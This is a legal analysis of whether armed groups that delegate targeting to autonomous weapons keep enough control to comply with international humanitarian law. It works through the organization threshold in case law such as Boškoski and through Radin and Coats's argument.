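# Armed groups that delegate targeting to autonomous weapons: do they keep enough control to comply with international humanitarian law?

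## Armed groups, the laws of war and weapons that select their own targets

An armed group is an organized force that is not part of any State's military and that fights a government or another such group. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must protect, binds armed groups as well as States. In 2024, legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote on its *Humanitarian Law and Policy Blog* that more than 60 States and 120 armed groups were taking part in over 120 armed conflicts. Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon system (AWS), it selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An armed group that fights with such weapons may not keep enough control over its attacks to comply with IHL.

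Suppose a group launches a dozen drones that circle above a road and dive on any vehicle shaped like the utility trucks the army has been using to move soldiers. At launch, the road carries only army traffic. Twenty minutes later, nearby shelling drives civilians onto it in trucks of the same make. The drones have no radio link, or the army is jamming it, so nobody in the group can recall them or restrict what they strike. A commander who does this once may have broken the law, but if the whole group fights this way every day, there is reason to doubt that it can implement the law at all.

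Radin and Coats (2016), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* that a group that used AWS extensively without sufficient control could lose its structural ability to comply with IHL. They conceded that their analysis was partly hypothetical, because the systems they discussed did not yet exist or had not yet reached the battlefield. Little has been published directly on this point since, and most of the legal debate about AWS concerns States.

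### When violence becomes an armed conflict

The rules of IHL on fighting begin to apply when there is an armed conflict. Riots, banditry and isolated attacks fall under domestic criminal law and human rights law. Between two States, any resort to armed force is enough for an armed conflict. The threshold is higher when an armed group is involved, and lawyers take it from a 1995 decision of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in the case of Duško Tadić. The tribunal held that a conflict exists where there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and an organized armed group, or between two such groups inside one State. Under the Tadić test, fighting is a non-international armed conflict if the violence is intense enough and any armed group that is a party is organized enough. States later wrote a similar test into the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International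 Criminal Court.

The ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) lists indicators of intensity such as the number and duration of clashes, the weapons and munitions used, the casualties, the destruction and the number of civilians who flee. There is no minimum duration, though the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would suffice. One-sided violence also counts, so if the drones over the road hit army trucks week after week, those strikes are part of the assessment even if the army never fires back.

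The organization criterion exists because this part of IHL binds "parties". A party has to be able to require its members to obey the law, which a loose crowd of fighters cannot do. Judges look at indicators such as command structure, discipline and logistics, and treat no single one as decisive. Radin and Coats thought AWS would mainly affect this criterion. They thought the weapons were less likely to change the intensity requirement, although a few people with many drones could meet it more easily.

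No central authority makes this classification. The parties must decide for themselves which law governs their operations. The ICRC reaches its own view, and courts or commissions of inquiry may reach theirs years later. The group's motive and the justice of its cause are irrelevant. Once an armed conflict exists, the rules on killing and detention change for both sides. A government may then target members of the group because of their membership, which peacetime law would not allow, and prosecutors may charge people on either side with war crimes, which require an armed conflict.

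### Common Article 3 and Additional Protocol II

Two treaty texts deal specifically with non-international armed conflicts. One is common Article 3, so called because it appears in identical words in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It applies in every such conflict. At a minimum, it requires humane treatment for people who take no part in the fighting or no longer do, including the wounded and the captured, and it bans murder, torture and hostage-taking.

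Additional Protocol II, adopted in 1977, goes further but covers fewer wars. On the ICRC's reading of its first article, the Protocol applies only if the Tadić conditions and four others are met. The fighting must take place on the territory of a State that has joined the Protocol, and that State's armed forces must be one of the sides, so a war between two armed groups falls outside it. The group must be under responsible command, meaning a command structure able to discipline its fighters and to plan and carry out operations. It must also control enough territory to mount "sustained and concerted military operations" and to implement the Protocol. Many conflicts fail these conditions. In 2016 Radin and Coats named India, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan, Syria and the United States among the States that had fought armed conflicts without ratifying the Protocol.

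The difference in wording matters for a group that relies on AWS. Additional Protocol II expressly requires a group to be able to carry out the law. Common Article 3 has no such clause, and the Guide to Humanitarian Law, a practical reference work, treats the omission as deliberate because the drafters did not want arguments about a group's organization to delay basic protection. Anyone who claims that a group must be able to comply before common Article 3 applies has to infer this, as Radin and Coats do, from the duties the article imposes on each party. Because common Article 3 sets the lowest threshold, any capacity requirement in practice depends mostly on this inference.

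Neither text has much on how to conduct an attack. The rules on attacks reach armed groups mainly through customary law, which arises from the general practice of States and binds even those who have not signed a treaty. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, 141 of the 161 customary rules that the ICRC identified in a 2005 study apply in non-international conflicts. The Special Court for Sierra Leone held in 2004 that customary IHL binds everyone involved in an armed conflict, whether or not they act for a State and whether or not they have consented.

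### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three of these customary rules decide whether an attack is lawful.

Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. Fighters are also protected if they surrender or if their wounds leave them defenceless. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The March 2026 version of the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while it is used for that purpose.

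Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Attacking a lone army truck on an empty road raises no proportionality problem. If the same truck stands beside a crowded market, destroying it would very probably be unlawful, although the truck remains a military objective. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect when launching the attack, so a strike that harms no civilians may still have been unlawful.

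Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take, as far as feasible, to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose weapons and timing with civilians in mind, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* illustrates verification with mobile rocket launchers. Even if such launchers are military objectives in general, somebody must establish that the object the sensor has detected is a launcher and not an ice-cream van.

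All of this depends on facts that can change within minutes. A soldier with a rifle can judge them at the moment of firing, but the user of an AWS must judge them at activation, before anyone knows what the weapon will hit. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its use, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. Sari (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, doubts that this can be enough for verification, because the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object and so cannot be fully met at activation. In the case of the trucks, the ICRC's approach means that the group was at fault when it launched the drones, if it could have foreseen that civilians would use the road. On Sari's reading, the group still had part of its duty to fulfil after it could no longer recall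 the drones.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Radin and Coats divide targeting into four functions, which they took from a working definition at a 2014 ICRC expert meeting. Acquiring a target means detecting something that might be one, tracking it means following it as it moves, selecting it means determining which object will be struck, and attacking it means applying force. Delegation here means leaving one or more of these functions to the weapon after a person has activated it. A drone that flies itself to a building its operator has chosen is autonomous only in navigation, and the ICRC does not count it as an autonomous weapon system.

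The weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, sound, weight or movement, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit. For the drones over the road, the profile is the outline of a truck and contains no information about who is inside.

Even a crude mine is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The pressure plate is the sensor, a certain weight is the target profile, and whoever steps on it, soldier or farmer, sets it off. A more sophisticated example is a drone with a camera and image-recognition software that can search a wide area and tell a tank from a tractor. The mine's effects are easier to confine to a place because it stays where somebody put it. The drone can discriminate better but may meet situations that its user never considered. In both cases, the user does not know which person or object will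 trigger the strike, or exactly when. Most AWS that States use today are more confined than either. They engage missiles, radars or warships, generally away from civilians, and an operator who can intervene almost always supervises them.

Lethal autonomous weapon systems still have no agreed legal definition. The closest is in a report adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 by the UN expert group on these weapons, which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries backed the text. The report describes a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The ICRC (2026) had called the draft description workable and urged States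 not to weaken it. Sari is less satisfied in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon, but now they need only operate together, so a sensor that merely could supply data for a strike might count as part of the system. If an armed group identified targets using scattered cameras and phones, it would be hard to say which of those devices were part of the weapon.

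The description is not legally binding. In November 2026 the Convention's review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia opposed the word "negotiate" until the other delegations accepted "elaborate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and States will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An assessor need not wait for the outcome, because the existing rules apply to any technology, from mines to drones.

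### An unlawful attack, an incapable group and a guilty person

Working out what went wrong when the drones hit the civilians' trucks means answering three questions, each with different evidence.

Whether the attack was unlawful depends on what the drones were set to strike, what the people who launched them knew about the road, and what they could have done to limit the danger.

A group's capacity to comply with IHL depends on its structure and how it fights as a whole. Radin and Coats stress that a group needs only the ability to comply, whether or not it does so. Isolated misuse of an AWS may violate IHL, but it reveals little about the group's structure. A disciplined force whose commanders could recall every drone but choose to let them hit civilians commits war crimes and remains a party to the conflict. Conversely, a group might release weapons that nobody in it understands or can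 stop and, by luck, kill only soldiers for a month. Its capacity to comply would still be in serious doubt, and on the ICRC's view each launch would be an indiscriminate attack because it amounts to firing blind.

Blame depends on what each person did, knew and could have prevented. An attack can breach IHL even if no one person meets the conditions for criminal guilt. In its position paper, the ICRC sets accountability aside as a separate problem, but insists that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack remain answerable for judging whether it is lawful.

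A court that mistakes an armed group's many unlawful strikes for an inability to comply with international humanitarian law could prevent anyone from being charged with war crimes for those strikes. If the court concludes that the group cannot comply, and is therefore not organized enough to be a party, the fighting may no longer count as an armed conflict. Prosecutors would then be left with ordinary criminal law.

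## How much organization and control the law requires of an armed group

To decide whether a group that fights with autonomous weapons is a party to a conflict, courts, commissions of inquiry and legal advisers first need a standard for how organized the group must be. For most conflicts, no treaty supplies one. Common Article 3 does not mention organization, and judges have described the minimum only loosely. Assessors therefore have to build the standard from the reasons for the organization criterion, one clause in Additional Protocol II and about thirty years of case law.

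### Why a party has to be organized

One of the three reasons Radin and Coats give for the criterion is that it keeps private violence out of the law of war. A "party" is a collective, so a man who shoots at police officers for his own reasons does not start an armed conflict, however many he kills. According to the ICRC, several delegates at the 1949 conference that drew up the Geneva Conventions wanted to be sure that common Article 3 would not cover banditry or internal disturbances.

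The organization criterion also reflects a time when sustained violence on the scale of a war required many people acting together in an organized way. Technology has weakened that connection between war and organization, and Radin and Coats expected extensive use of AWS to weaken it much further.

The reason they consider most important is compliance: somebody in the group must have enough authority to make the rest obey the law.

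When a group uses autonomous weapons, these reasons can support different conclusions about whether it is organized enough. Five people with a warehouse full of drones might produce violence on the scale of a war and still hardly be a collective. A force of two thousand with brigades and a general staff is plainly a collective that can sustain a war. If it releases weapons that nobody can restrain, the only doubt is whether it can comply with the law, and the conclusion depends on how much weight the assessor gives to compliance.

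### What the treaties require

Only Additional Protocol II expressly requires that a group be able to comply. Under Article 1(1), the group must control enough of the State's territory to sustain coordinated operations and implement the Protocol. The Protocol obliges a group to care for the wounded and hold prisoners decently, which is difficult without a place that the army cannot enter at will. According to the ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Additional Protocols, the conditions have "a degree of realism" because they impose these duties only on groups with the minimum infrastructure to carry them out. The Protocol does not specify how much territory is enough. In the ICRC's view, the government must have lost control of the area, and the assessment depends partly on the area's terrain, size, accessibility and population.

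A group might run a hospital and a prison in a valley it controls but be unable to restrain its drones. It can apply the Protocol's rules on prisoners and the wounded. But the Protocol also forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 1(1) does not limit "implement" to the rules that a group carries out behind its own lines. An assessor applying the Protocol therefore also has to examine the group's control over its weapons.

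Common Article 3 opens by obliging every party to observe at least the rules it goes on to list. Radin and Coats infer from this that a party must have the structure to apply those rules.

That inference is open to challenge, because a party can have a duty without the means to perform it. A State whose army has dissolved into looting bands is still bound by the Geneva Conventions, and IHL applies to a war between two States however organized their armies are. One can fairly reply that a State continues to exist when its army falls apart, whereas an armed group is nothing more than its organization. If no one in the group can make the others obey, there is no entity for the law to bind. This reply justifies requiring a group to have some authority over its members, but it is a weaker justification for requiring the ability to comply with every rule of IHL.

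### Responsible command

Lawyers use "responsible command" in two senses. One concerns the individual commander, who may be criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates. The other, used in Article 1(1), concerns whether the group is organized well enough to plan operations and discipline its fighters. According to the 1987 Commentary, the group does not need a hierarchy like a regular army's, and discipline need only come from a de facto authority, one that fighters obey in practice whatever its legal title. The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda used almost the same definition in its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu.

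Several commentators hold that common Article 3 also presupposes a responsible command, although it does not use the term. National courts have reached different conclusions. In 1997 a Belgian military court refused to treat the fighting in Somalia in 1993 as an armed conflict under common Article 3, because the groups involved were irregular and anarchic and had no responsible command. In 2006 a Peruvian court considered the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, whose war with the state had killed more than 69,000 people. The court took the group's pattern of terrorist attacks as a sign that it lacked responsible command in the Protocol's sense, but still applied common Article 3. The two decisions are compatible only if common Article 3 sets a lower requirement than the Protocol, which the Shining Path met and the Somali groups did not.

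A commander can discipline only the people who use autonomous weapons, for example by punishing or retraining a crew that launched drones towards a market, or by taking its drones away. To judge whether a group that relies on these weapons has responsible command, an assessor therefore has to examine the group's authority over the people who acquire, program and launch the weapons.

### The Boškoski and Tarčulovski judgment

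The most detailed statement of the standard comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008) concerned crimes against ethnic Albanian villagers in August 2001 in what is now North Macedonia, where the army and police were fighting an Albanian insurgent force, the National Liberation Army (NLA). The accused were the interior minister and a police officer. Their lawyers argued that there had been no armed conflict, and Tarčulovski's added that the NLA's leaders had no authority over their forces on the ground. If the judges had agreed, the war crimes charges against both men would have failed, so a finding that a rebel group is incapable of complying with the law can protect its opponents from such charges.

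In paragraph 196 the judges held that a group's leaders must, at a minimum, be able to exercise some control over its members, so that the group can implement the basic obligations of common Article 3. They endorsed an earlier chamber's refusal to set a stricter test in the 2005 case of Fatmir Limaj, which concerned the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA). The defence in that case had wanted proof that the group had a method of punishing breaches, or that it met the conditions of Additional Protocol II, but the chamber held that "some degree of organisation" was enough. The judges in 2008 also relied on the drafting of the Rome Statute, during which delegates had rejected a proposal to apply the Protocol's threshold to some of the war crimes committed in non-international conflicts.

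In paragraphs 199 to 203, the judges then sorted the evidence used by earlier chambers into five groups of indicators. Each group of indicators has a counterpart in a force that uses AWS, although the judges did not have these weapons in mind.

| Indicators | Evidence in earlier cases | Possible evidence in a group that uses AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | General staff, headquarters, ranks, internal regulations, a spokesperson | Who may authorize a launch, and whether units report what the weapons hit |
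| Organized operations | A unified strategy, zones of responsibility, coordination between units, orders that reach them | Whether commanders coordinate the attacks or only the machines do |
| Logistics | Recruitment, training, weapons supply, uniforms, communications | Workshops, software, trained crews, radio links to the weapons |
| Discipline and ability to implement common Article 3 | Disciplinary rules and mechanisms, training, regulations that members actually receive | Limits on where and when crews may launch, and penalties for ignoring them |
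| Speaking with one voice | Political negotiations, ceasefires, peace accords | Whether a ceasefire order stops weapons that are already in the air |

The judges repeated an earlier chamber's view that no single indicator is essential. Only the indicators of discipline concern compliance with the law. The rest measure how well a group fights and negotiates, and AWS could improve several of them. A simple count of indicators might therefore make a group with good workshops and well-timed drone raids look more organized even as its control over what the drones strike weakens.

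The judges applied the standard generously to the NLA. In June 2001 it had between 2,000 and 2,500 fighters and about 1,000 people in support. By August four brigades were functioning, none fully manned, and two more were forming. Supplies moved by tractor, donkey and mule. The NLA had written rules that required brigade commanders to respect civilians and observe the laws of war, and that recognized the ICTY's jurisdiction over crimes by its members. But the judges had no direct evidence that anyone had distributed or enforced these rules across the force. They relied on a 2001 NATO document that described the NLA as well armed and well disciplined, and inferred that it had "a basic system of discipline".

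The judges acknowledged that the NLA had not finished building a command structure by August 2001. They found it organized enough by then because it had achieved military success against a much larger army and police force, could recruit and arm its members, and could negotiate and keep agreements, including one with NATO to disarm. In the first months of the year, by contrast, they found that the NLA had consisted mainly of small local groups acting largely on their own initiative. Since a group can reach the required level of organization within months, an assessor has to specify the date to which a finding applies. A group can presumably also fall back below that level if it loses its command structure.

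The judges' reasons for this conclusion are nearly all military or diplomatic. They stated in paragraph 196 that leaders need enough control to implement the law, but they did not ask whether the NLA could meet each obligation of common Article 3. They treated its success and coherence as sufficient evidence. This inference is riskier with AWS, because military success may come from the weapons and reveal little about anyone's authority over other people.

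### Frequent violations and the ability to comply

The defence in the ICTY case argued that NLA fighters broke the law so often that their leaders must have been unable to stop them, and the judges accepted part of this argument. In paragraph 204 they agreed that many violations may, in some instances, indicate poor discipline and a lack of hierarchical command, citing a 2004 ICRC study, *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, as evidence that most violations occur where soldiers lack clear instruction and discipline. But they added that some terrorist attacks require a good deal of planning and a coordinated command.

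Under paragraph 205, so long as a group has the organizational ability to comply with international humanitarian law, even a pattern of violations "would not necessarily suggest" that it is too disorganized to be a party to an armed conflict. A court "cannot merely infer" disorganization from the frequency of violations, but must examine how the attacks were planned and carried out, especially whether they followed a strategy ordered by the leaders or members acted on their own.

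The judgment thereby departs from an older idea that it cites in a footnote. According to an ICRC commentary on the Second Geneva Convention, a rebel group that does not apply common Article 3 proves right those who regard its actions as "mere acts of anarchy or brigandage". On that approach, a group would lose its status by failing to apply the article. Paragraph 205 rules this out, so a group does not escape the law of war crimes merely because it commits many violations.

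A loss of control over AWS is hard to classify as either leaders' strategy or members' initiative. Suppose the leaders order crews to launch drones over a road every morning, the crews obey, and the drones strike civilians' trucks that nobody in the group has chosen. The launches are a strategy ordered from above, which under paragraph 205 is evidence of organization. But nobody ordered the strikes on the civilians, and no member disobeyed orders. Lawyers for the group's opponents would argue that a force that cannot restrain its weapons does not meet the rule's opening condition, "so long as" the group is able to comply. The judges did not have to consider this argument because they were looking for disobedience by people.

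### Is the capacity to comply a requirement?

Radin and Coats accept that the indicators are not requirements, so a group may lack a headquarters, uniforms or a spokesperson and still be a party. But they hold that the law requires, as a minimum, a system of control that gives the group the ability to comply with IHL. Logistics and military success cannot make up for the absence of such a system. They also think that courts have often looked for more organization than common Article 3 demands, because judges picture something like a State's army. They think a group can be small, simple and informal, provided that its structure allows it to carry out the law. They admit that the level and type of control required are unclear.

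Other scholars have looked for a fixed minimum. Jann Kleffner holds that one cannot reasonably call a group organized unless it has some form of command structure, expressed in disciplinary rules and mechanisms. Tilman Rodenhäuser reviewed treaties, practice and case law in detail and arrived at three connected criteria. The group must be a collective entity with a certain command structure, be able to comply with basic humanitarian rules, and be capable of sufficiently intense violence. The second criterion is close to Radin and Coats's requirement, although "basic humanitarian rules" are narrower than IHL as a whole.

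The opposing view is that judges weigh all the evidence and that strength in one respect can compensate for weakness in another. The ICRC wrote in 2024 that classification does not depend on the presence of all the indicators, "nor of any one in particular". It does require that a group's forces be under a certain command structure and be able to sustain military operations. Its list of indicators includes disciplinary rules but has no separate entry for the ability to comply with humanitarian law. The list that the International Criminal Court used in its 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, has no such entry either. It covers hierarchy, command structure and rules, available equipment, the ability to plan and execute operations, and the extent and intensity of the group's military involvement.

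The 2008 case of Ramush Haradinaj, a KLA commander, is hard to reconcile with a strict minimum standard of organization. The ICTY found the KLA organized enough at a time when it had no functioning system of internal discipline. Its rudimentary command consisted largely of a charismatic leader who coordinated village defence units that had formed spontaneously. Kleffner's test, taken literally, would have excluded the KLA. Radin and Coats could answer that such a leader may still be able to make fighters obey without a disciplinary code. On that reading, their requirement can be quite undemanding for a group armed with rifles.

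Boškoski partly supports both sides. Paragraph 196 is worded as a minimum requirement, while paragraphs 198 to 203 are worded as indicators and list the ability to implement common Article 3 as one of many. The passages are most consistent if authority over members is the minimum and the indicators are evidence of it. On that reading, a group in which nobody can give orders to other members is not a party to the conflict, however much destruction it can cause. The judgment does not establish that a group must be able to comply with every rule on attacks.

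That gap matters a great deal for AWS. Paragraph 196 ties control to the "basic obligations" of common Article 3, which mostly concern people in the group's hands or out of the fight. A group might meet all of them in its prisons and clinics while being unable to predict what its drones will hit. Radin and Coats set a stricter standard than the wording of paragraph 196, because they measure capacity against the customary rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They could defend this by arguing that a party must be able to follow the customary rules too, since these apply in every armed conflict, and that a drone which kills a wounded or surrendering soldier breaches common Article 3 itself. These arguments have force, but no court in the cases discussed here has refused to recognize a group as a party because it could not carry out the rules on targeting.

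### Decentralized groups

The same dispute arises over groups that have no central chain of command, which are common in present conflicts. These groups consist of small units or cells under a loose common leadership. Local commanders keep most of the authority over their own fighters, and the leadership has no settled means of disciplining them. Often no cell is organized enough to be a party by itself, so only the group as a whole could qualify. If it does not, the fighters are generally civilians under IHL, or under human rights law if there is no armed conflict.

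Those who would recognize groups that lack a chain of command rely on operational command. The leadership has this if it can assign missions to local commanders, deploy and move units, and choose which decisions to leave to those commanders. It need not choose each target or supervise each attack. A shared strategy, common rules, and joint supply and training can make up for the missing chain of command, and intense fighting over a long period is further evidence of coordination.

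During the Central African Republic's war between the Seleka rebels and the anti-balaka militias, initially independent groups joined into a single anti-balaka movement, Diplomat Magazine reports. It adds that the International Criminal Court found that Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona had played a central part in formalizing the movement's structure. On 24 July 2025 the court convicted Ngaïssona and another leader, Alfred Yékatom, of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed between December 2013 and August 2014, and sentenced Ngaïssona to 12 years and Yékatom to 15, according to Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic ICC convicts two anti-balaka leaders* (2025). War crimes require an armed conflict, so the law can still apply to a movement that began as scattered local groups.

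If leaders may leave target selection to a cell commander thirty kilometres away, the law of organization does not require them to control every strike, which gives some support to a group that uses AWS. But a cell commander is a person who can understand a prohibition, notice that the road has filled with civilians, and lose the command for ignoring them. If the cell then delegates target selection to a weapon that it cannot recall, there may be no person who still controls the attack. An assessor should therefore check who, if anyone, has that control before treating an AWS unit as another kind of cell.

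Inferring a group's organization from the intensity of fighting also requires care. The ICRC insists that organization and intensity are separate conditions, but it allows an assessor who knows little about a group's command to infer from the number and duration of clashes that the group can mount coordinated operations and obtain weapons. That inference was sound when a month of heavy fighting required hundreds of people, but it is much weaker if a dozen people can launch swarms of autonomous weapons every night.

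There is also a policy argument for a low threshold. When fighting looks like war, it can seem artificial to deny that IHL applies and leave the government with rules designed for policing. In 1949 this argument was mainly humanitarian, since a wide reading of common Article 3 protected more people. Radin and Coats observe that the incentives have since shifted. Some States now prefer IHL because it allows more force, and human rights law often protects people better. A generous reading of "organized" makes war crimes law apply, but it also lets a government kill people because they belong to the group. This weakens the humanitarian case for recognizing a group that barely controls its weapons.

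### What each view makes the assessor ask

If the capacity to comply is a requirement, the assessor starts by supposing that the leaders of the group with drones over the road ordered tonight that no drone strike a vehicle carrying civilians. Would the order reach the launch crews, and would the crews obey? Could they carry it out with the drones they have, by limiting the area, the hours or the target profile? If not, could the leaders at least take the drones out of use? The group's past conduct is evidence on these points, but neither past strikes on civilians nor a written code of conduct that never left headquarters settles them. The NLA's experience suggests, however, that courts will accept indirect proof of discipline.

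If the capacity to comply is one indicator among several, the assessor weighs the loss of control over weapons against the rest of the evidence. A group that recruits, trains, holds territory and keeps its ceasefires would probably remain a party to the conflict even if it could do little about its drones after launch. The assessor also has to ask whether each piece of evidence reflects the group's organization or its software. If twelve drones arrive over a road at the same moment, a staff may have planned the raid, or the group may have used software that anyone could have bought.

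Both views hold that a loose crowd of drone owners who take no orders is not a party to the conflict, and that a disciplined force that can limit and withdraw its weapons but chooses to terrorize civilians with them is one. They differ on a force whose members obey their leaders but whose weapons cannot be controlled after launch. Additional Protocol II makes the ability to "implement" it a condition, so the assessor has to decide whether such a force has that ability. Under common Article 3, the case law supports asking first whether the leaders have authority over the people who use the weapons. An assessor who also requires the ability to apply the rules on targeting should say that this rests on Radin and Coats's inference, because paragraph 196 does not require that ability.

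## Whether handing targeting to machines can remove a group's ability to comply

Radin and Coats thought that a force whose members obey orders could still fail the organization criterion if it fought mostly with weapons that nobody could adjust after launch. They argued this in little more than a page, and cautiously. Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. An armed group can be a party to a non-international armed conflict only if its structure gives it the ability to comply with IHL.
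2. A group has that ability only if it has a system of control.
3. The people who launch an AWS judge the attack under IHL at that moment, but conditions may change while the weapon is operating, and their judgement may then no longer hold.
4. If those people cannot adjust the weapon to the change, and the weapon cannot adapt by itself, the attack may violate the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.
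5. If a group fights in this way pervasively, its structure may no longer give it the ability to comply.
6. Without that ability, the group is not organized enough to be a party.

Anyone who regards the capacity to comply as one indicator among several will reject step 1, and will take the other steps to show only that one indicator has weakened.

Step 3 depends on where the weapon operates and for how long. Conditions have almost no time to change when a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles for a few seconds, but they have plenty of time when drones circle a road for an hour.

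Step 4 requires the people and the weapon to fail at the same time. A group can keep control without a radio link. In a footnote, Radin and Coats cite a project at their college that suggested programming control into the weapon, or supplying it through a tether or some means of monitoring. If a crew sets its drones to shut down after ten minutes because the road could fill with civilians in twenty, it keeps some control even if the army jams every frequency.

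Step 5 requires the lack of control to be pervasive, not the harm. Radin and Coats stress that isolated use is not enough, even if it breaks the law, while launches that happen to kill only soldiers still count. The argument is therefore compatible with the Boškoski ruling that a court may not infer disorganization merely from frequent violations. Radin and Coats do not specify what share of a group's attacks would be enough.

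### Simpler and smaller groups

Radin and Coats expected AWS to change armed groups in two other ways, neither of which need reduce their capacity to comply.

Autonomous weapons could simplify a group's structure. Machines need no food, barracks or pay. Coordination could be done largely through programming, and drones could replace the small teams that staff roadblocks, so whole tiers of the hierarchy might disappear. Judges would then find less of what they usually treat as evidence of organization. But Radin and Coats thought a simpler structure might even make it easier for a group to follow the law.

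Groups could also become much smaller. Radin and Coats imagine one with five members who can comply with IHL and whose weapons produce violence on the scale of a war. They doubt that the treaties' drafters would have regarded five people as a collective. If five were enough, the organization criterion would be "close to meaningless" and the test would depend almost entirely on the intensity of the violence. A group of five might therefore fail the criterion even though it can comply with IHL.

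In practice, these changes are harder to separate from a loss of control than the article suggests. When drones replace the team at a roadblock, the group loses the people who could have seen that an approaching vehicle was an ambulance. Five people with three hundred drones may follow orders perfectly and still have nobody free to watch most of the drones. A simpler or smaller group keeps its capacity to comply only if the remaining members can supervise the weapons or confine them in advance.

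### Control over members and control over weapons

Radin and Coats base the need for a system of control on sources about control over people. They write that a group needs a command structure that gives it control over its members, and they quote paragraph 196 of Boškoski to the same effect. Four pages later they discuss control over weapons, but they never argue that control over members includes control over weapons. A critic can therefore accept steps 1 and 2 and still argue that a force whose crews obey every order has all the control the case law requires.

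Their best reply is that judges required control over members so that the group could carry out the law. In a group armed with rifles, whoever controls the fighters also controls their shots. With an AWS, a commander can have complete authority over the crew but no control over what happens twenty minutes after launch. The crew may then be unable to carry out an order to spare civilians.

Older weapons weaken this reply. Geiss (2013), in *Cyber Warfare*, considered it beyond doubt that the Taliban and the FARC, the Colombian guerrilla force, were organized enough to be parties to a conflict. Both made heavy use of mines and improvised bombs that go off when someone steps on or drives over them, and nobody in either group could stop such a device from killing a farmer. One can answer that these groups also fought in other ways, and that a mine stays where it is put, so its users can choose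 the place, record it and warn people. But if years of mine-laying did not put these groups' organization in doubt, an assessor would need evidence of a far more complete loss of control to conclude that a group using drones was not organized enough.

A defensible version of step 2 combines the two kinds of control. Leaders need authority over the members, and members need some way to carry out a lawful order with the weapons they have. A group can meet the second condition without steering a weapon in flight, for instance by using timers, limiting the area or choosing another weapon.

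### Leaders who can stop the launches

A more damaging objection is that the group can choose another weapon, or none. If the leaders of the group with drones over the road cannot recall any of them but can stop all launches from tomorrow morning, the group still has the capacity to comply. That capacity concerns what a group's structure allows it to do over time, not only in the minutes after one launch. IHL does not entitle anyone to use a weapon they cannot use lawfully, so a group that puts such a weapon away is complying.

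A group that has replaced its fighters with drones can still comply with international humanitarian law by giving up the drones, even if that means giving up the war. In the same way, a force whose only effective weapon was poison gas could comply by not using it, however badly the war then went.

Radin and Coats have a better reply where an order to stop would come too late. They describe swarms of cheap devices that armed groups might scatter to create no-go areas, much as they use mines. If thousands of these devices remain active for months and nobody can switch them off, the leaders can order their forces to stop scattering more but can't prevent violations by those already in place. The reply also has some force if the leaders never learn what their weapons hit, because they have no reason to give the order. If a drone transmits nothing and destroys itself, its crew has nothing to report,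 although in most wars the leaders would hear about the strike from the victims' side.

These cases are narrow, and the objection succeeds for most groups that use autonomous weapons. The assessor then has to ask whether the leaders could take the weapons out of use and whether the crews would obey. A group whose cells each have their own drones and ignore the leaders would fail that test, but it would also fail if the cells had only rifles.

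### Groups that could keep control and do not

Some groups will lack control because they chose not to pay for radio links, timers and trained observers, which cost money that could buy more drones. Radin and Coats write of an "inability" to modify the weapons, but a group that declines to buy the means of control is unwilling rather than unable. It still has the capacity to comply, and its leaders are responsible for not using it.

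The distinction between choosing not to exercise control and being unable to becomes less clear with time. If a group has gone two years without training anyone to change a target profile or monitor a flight, it could not restore control within a week even if its leaders wanted to. An assessor judging the group's capacity on a particular date might then find that it is unable to exercise control, though this began as a choice. But the leaders could still stop the launches, so this argument supports Radin and Coats only in the narrow cases where an order to stop would come too late.

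Jamming poses a harder problem for their argument. If the army cuts every radio link, the group can no longer adjust its weapons, for reasons unrelated to its structure. It would be absurd if a government could end an armed conflict in law by jamming radio links. An assessor can avoid this result by treating jamming as a condition that crews must expect. A crew that launches drones into an area where it knows the link will fail has decided to fight without the link, and the assessor can judge that decision like any other.

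### Weapons that follow the rules better than fighters do

Step 4 also allows for a weapon that adapts by itself. A drone that could tell an army truck from a family's truck, and turned away when the data were unclear, might spare more civilians than a frightened young fighter with a rocket launcher. Kwik (2022), in *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, accepts that the characteristics of autonomous weapons could reduce as well as increase a group's tendency to violate the laws of war. On Radin and Coats's premises, a group with weapons like this drone could delegate every targeting function and keep its capacity to comply.

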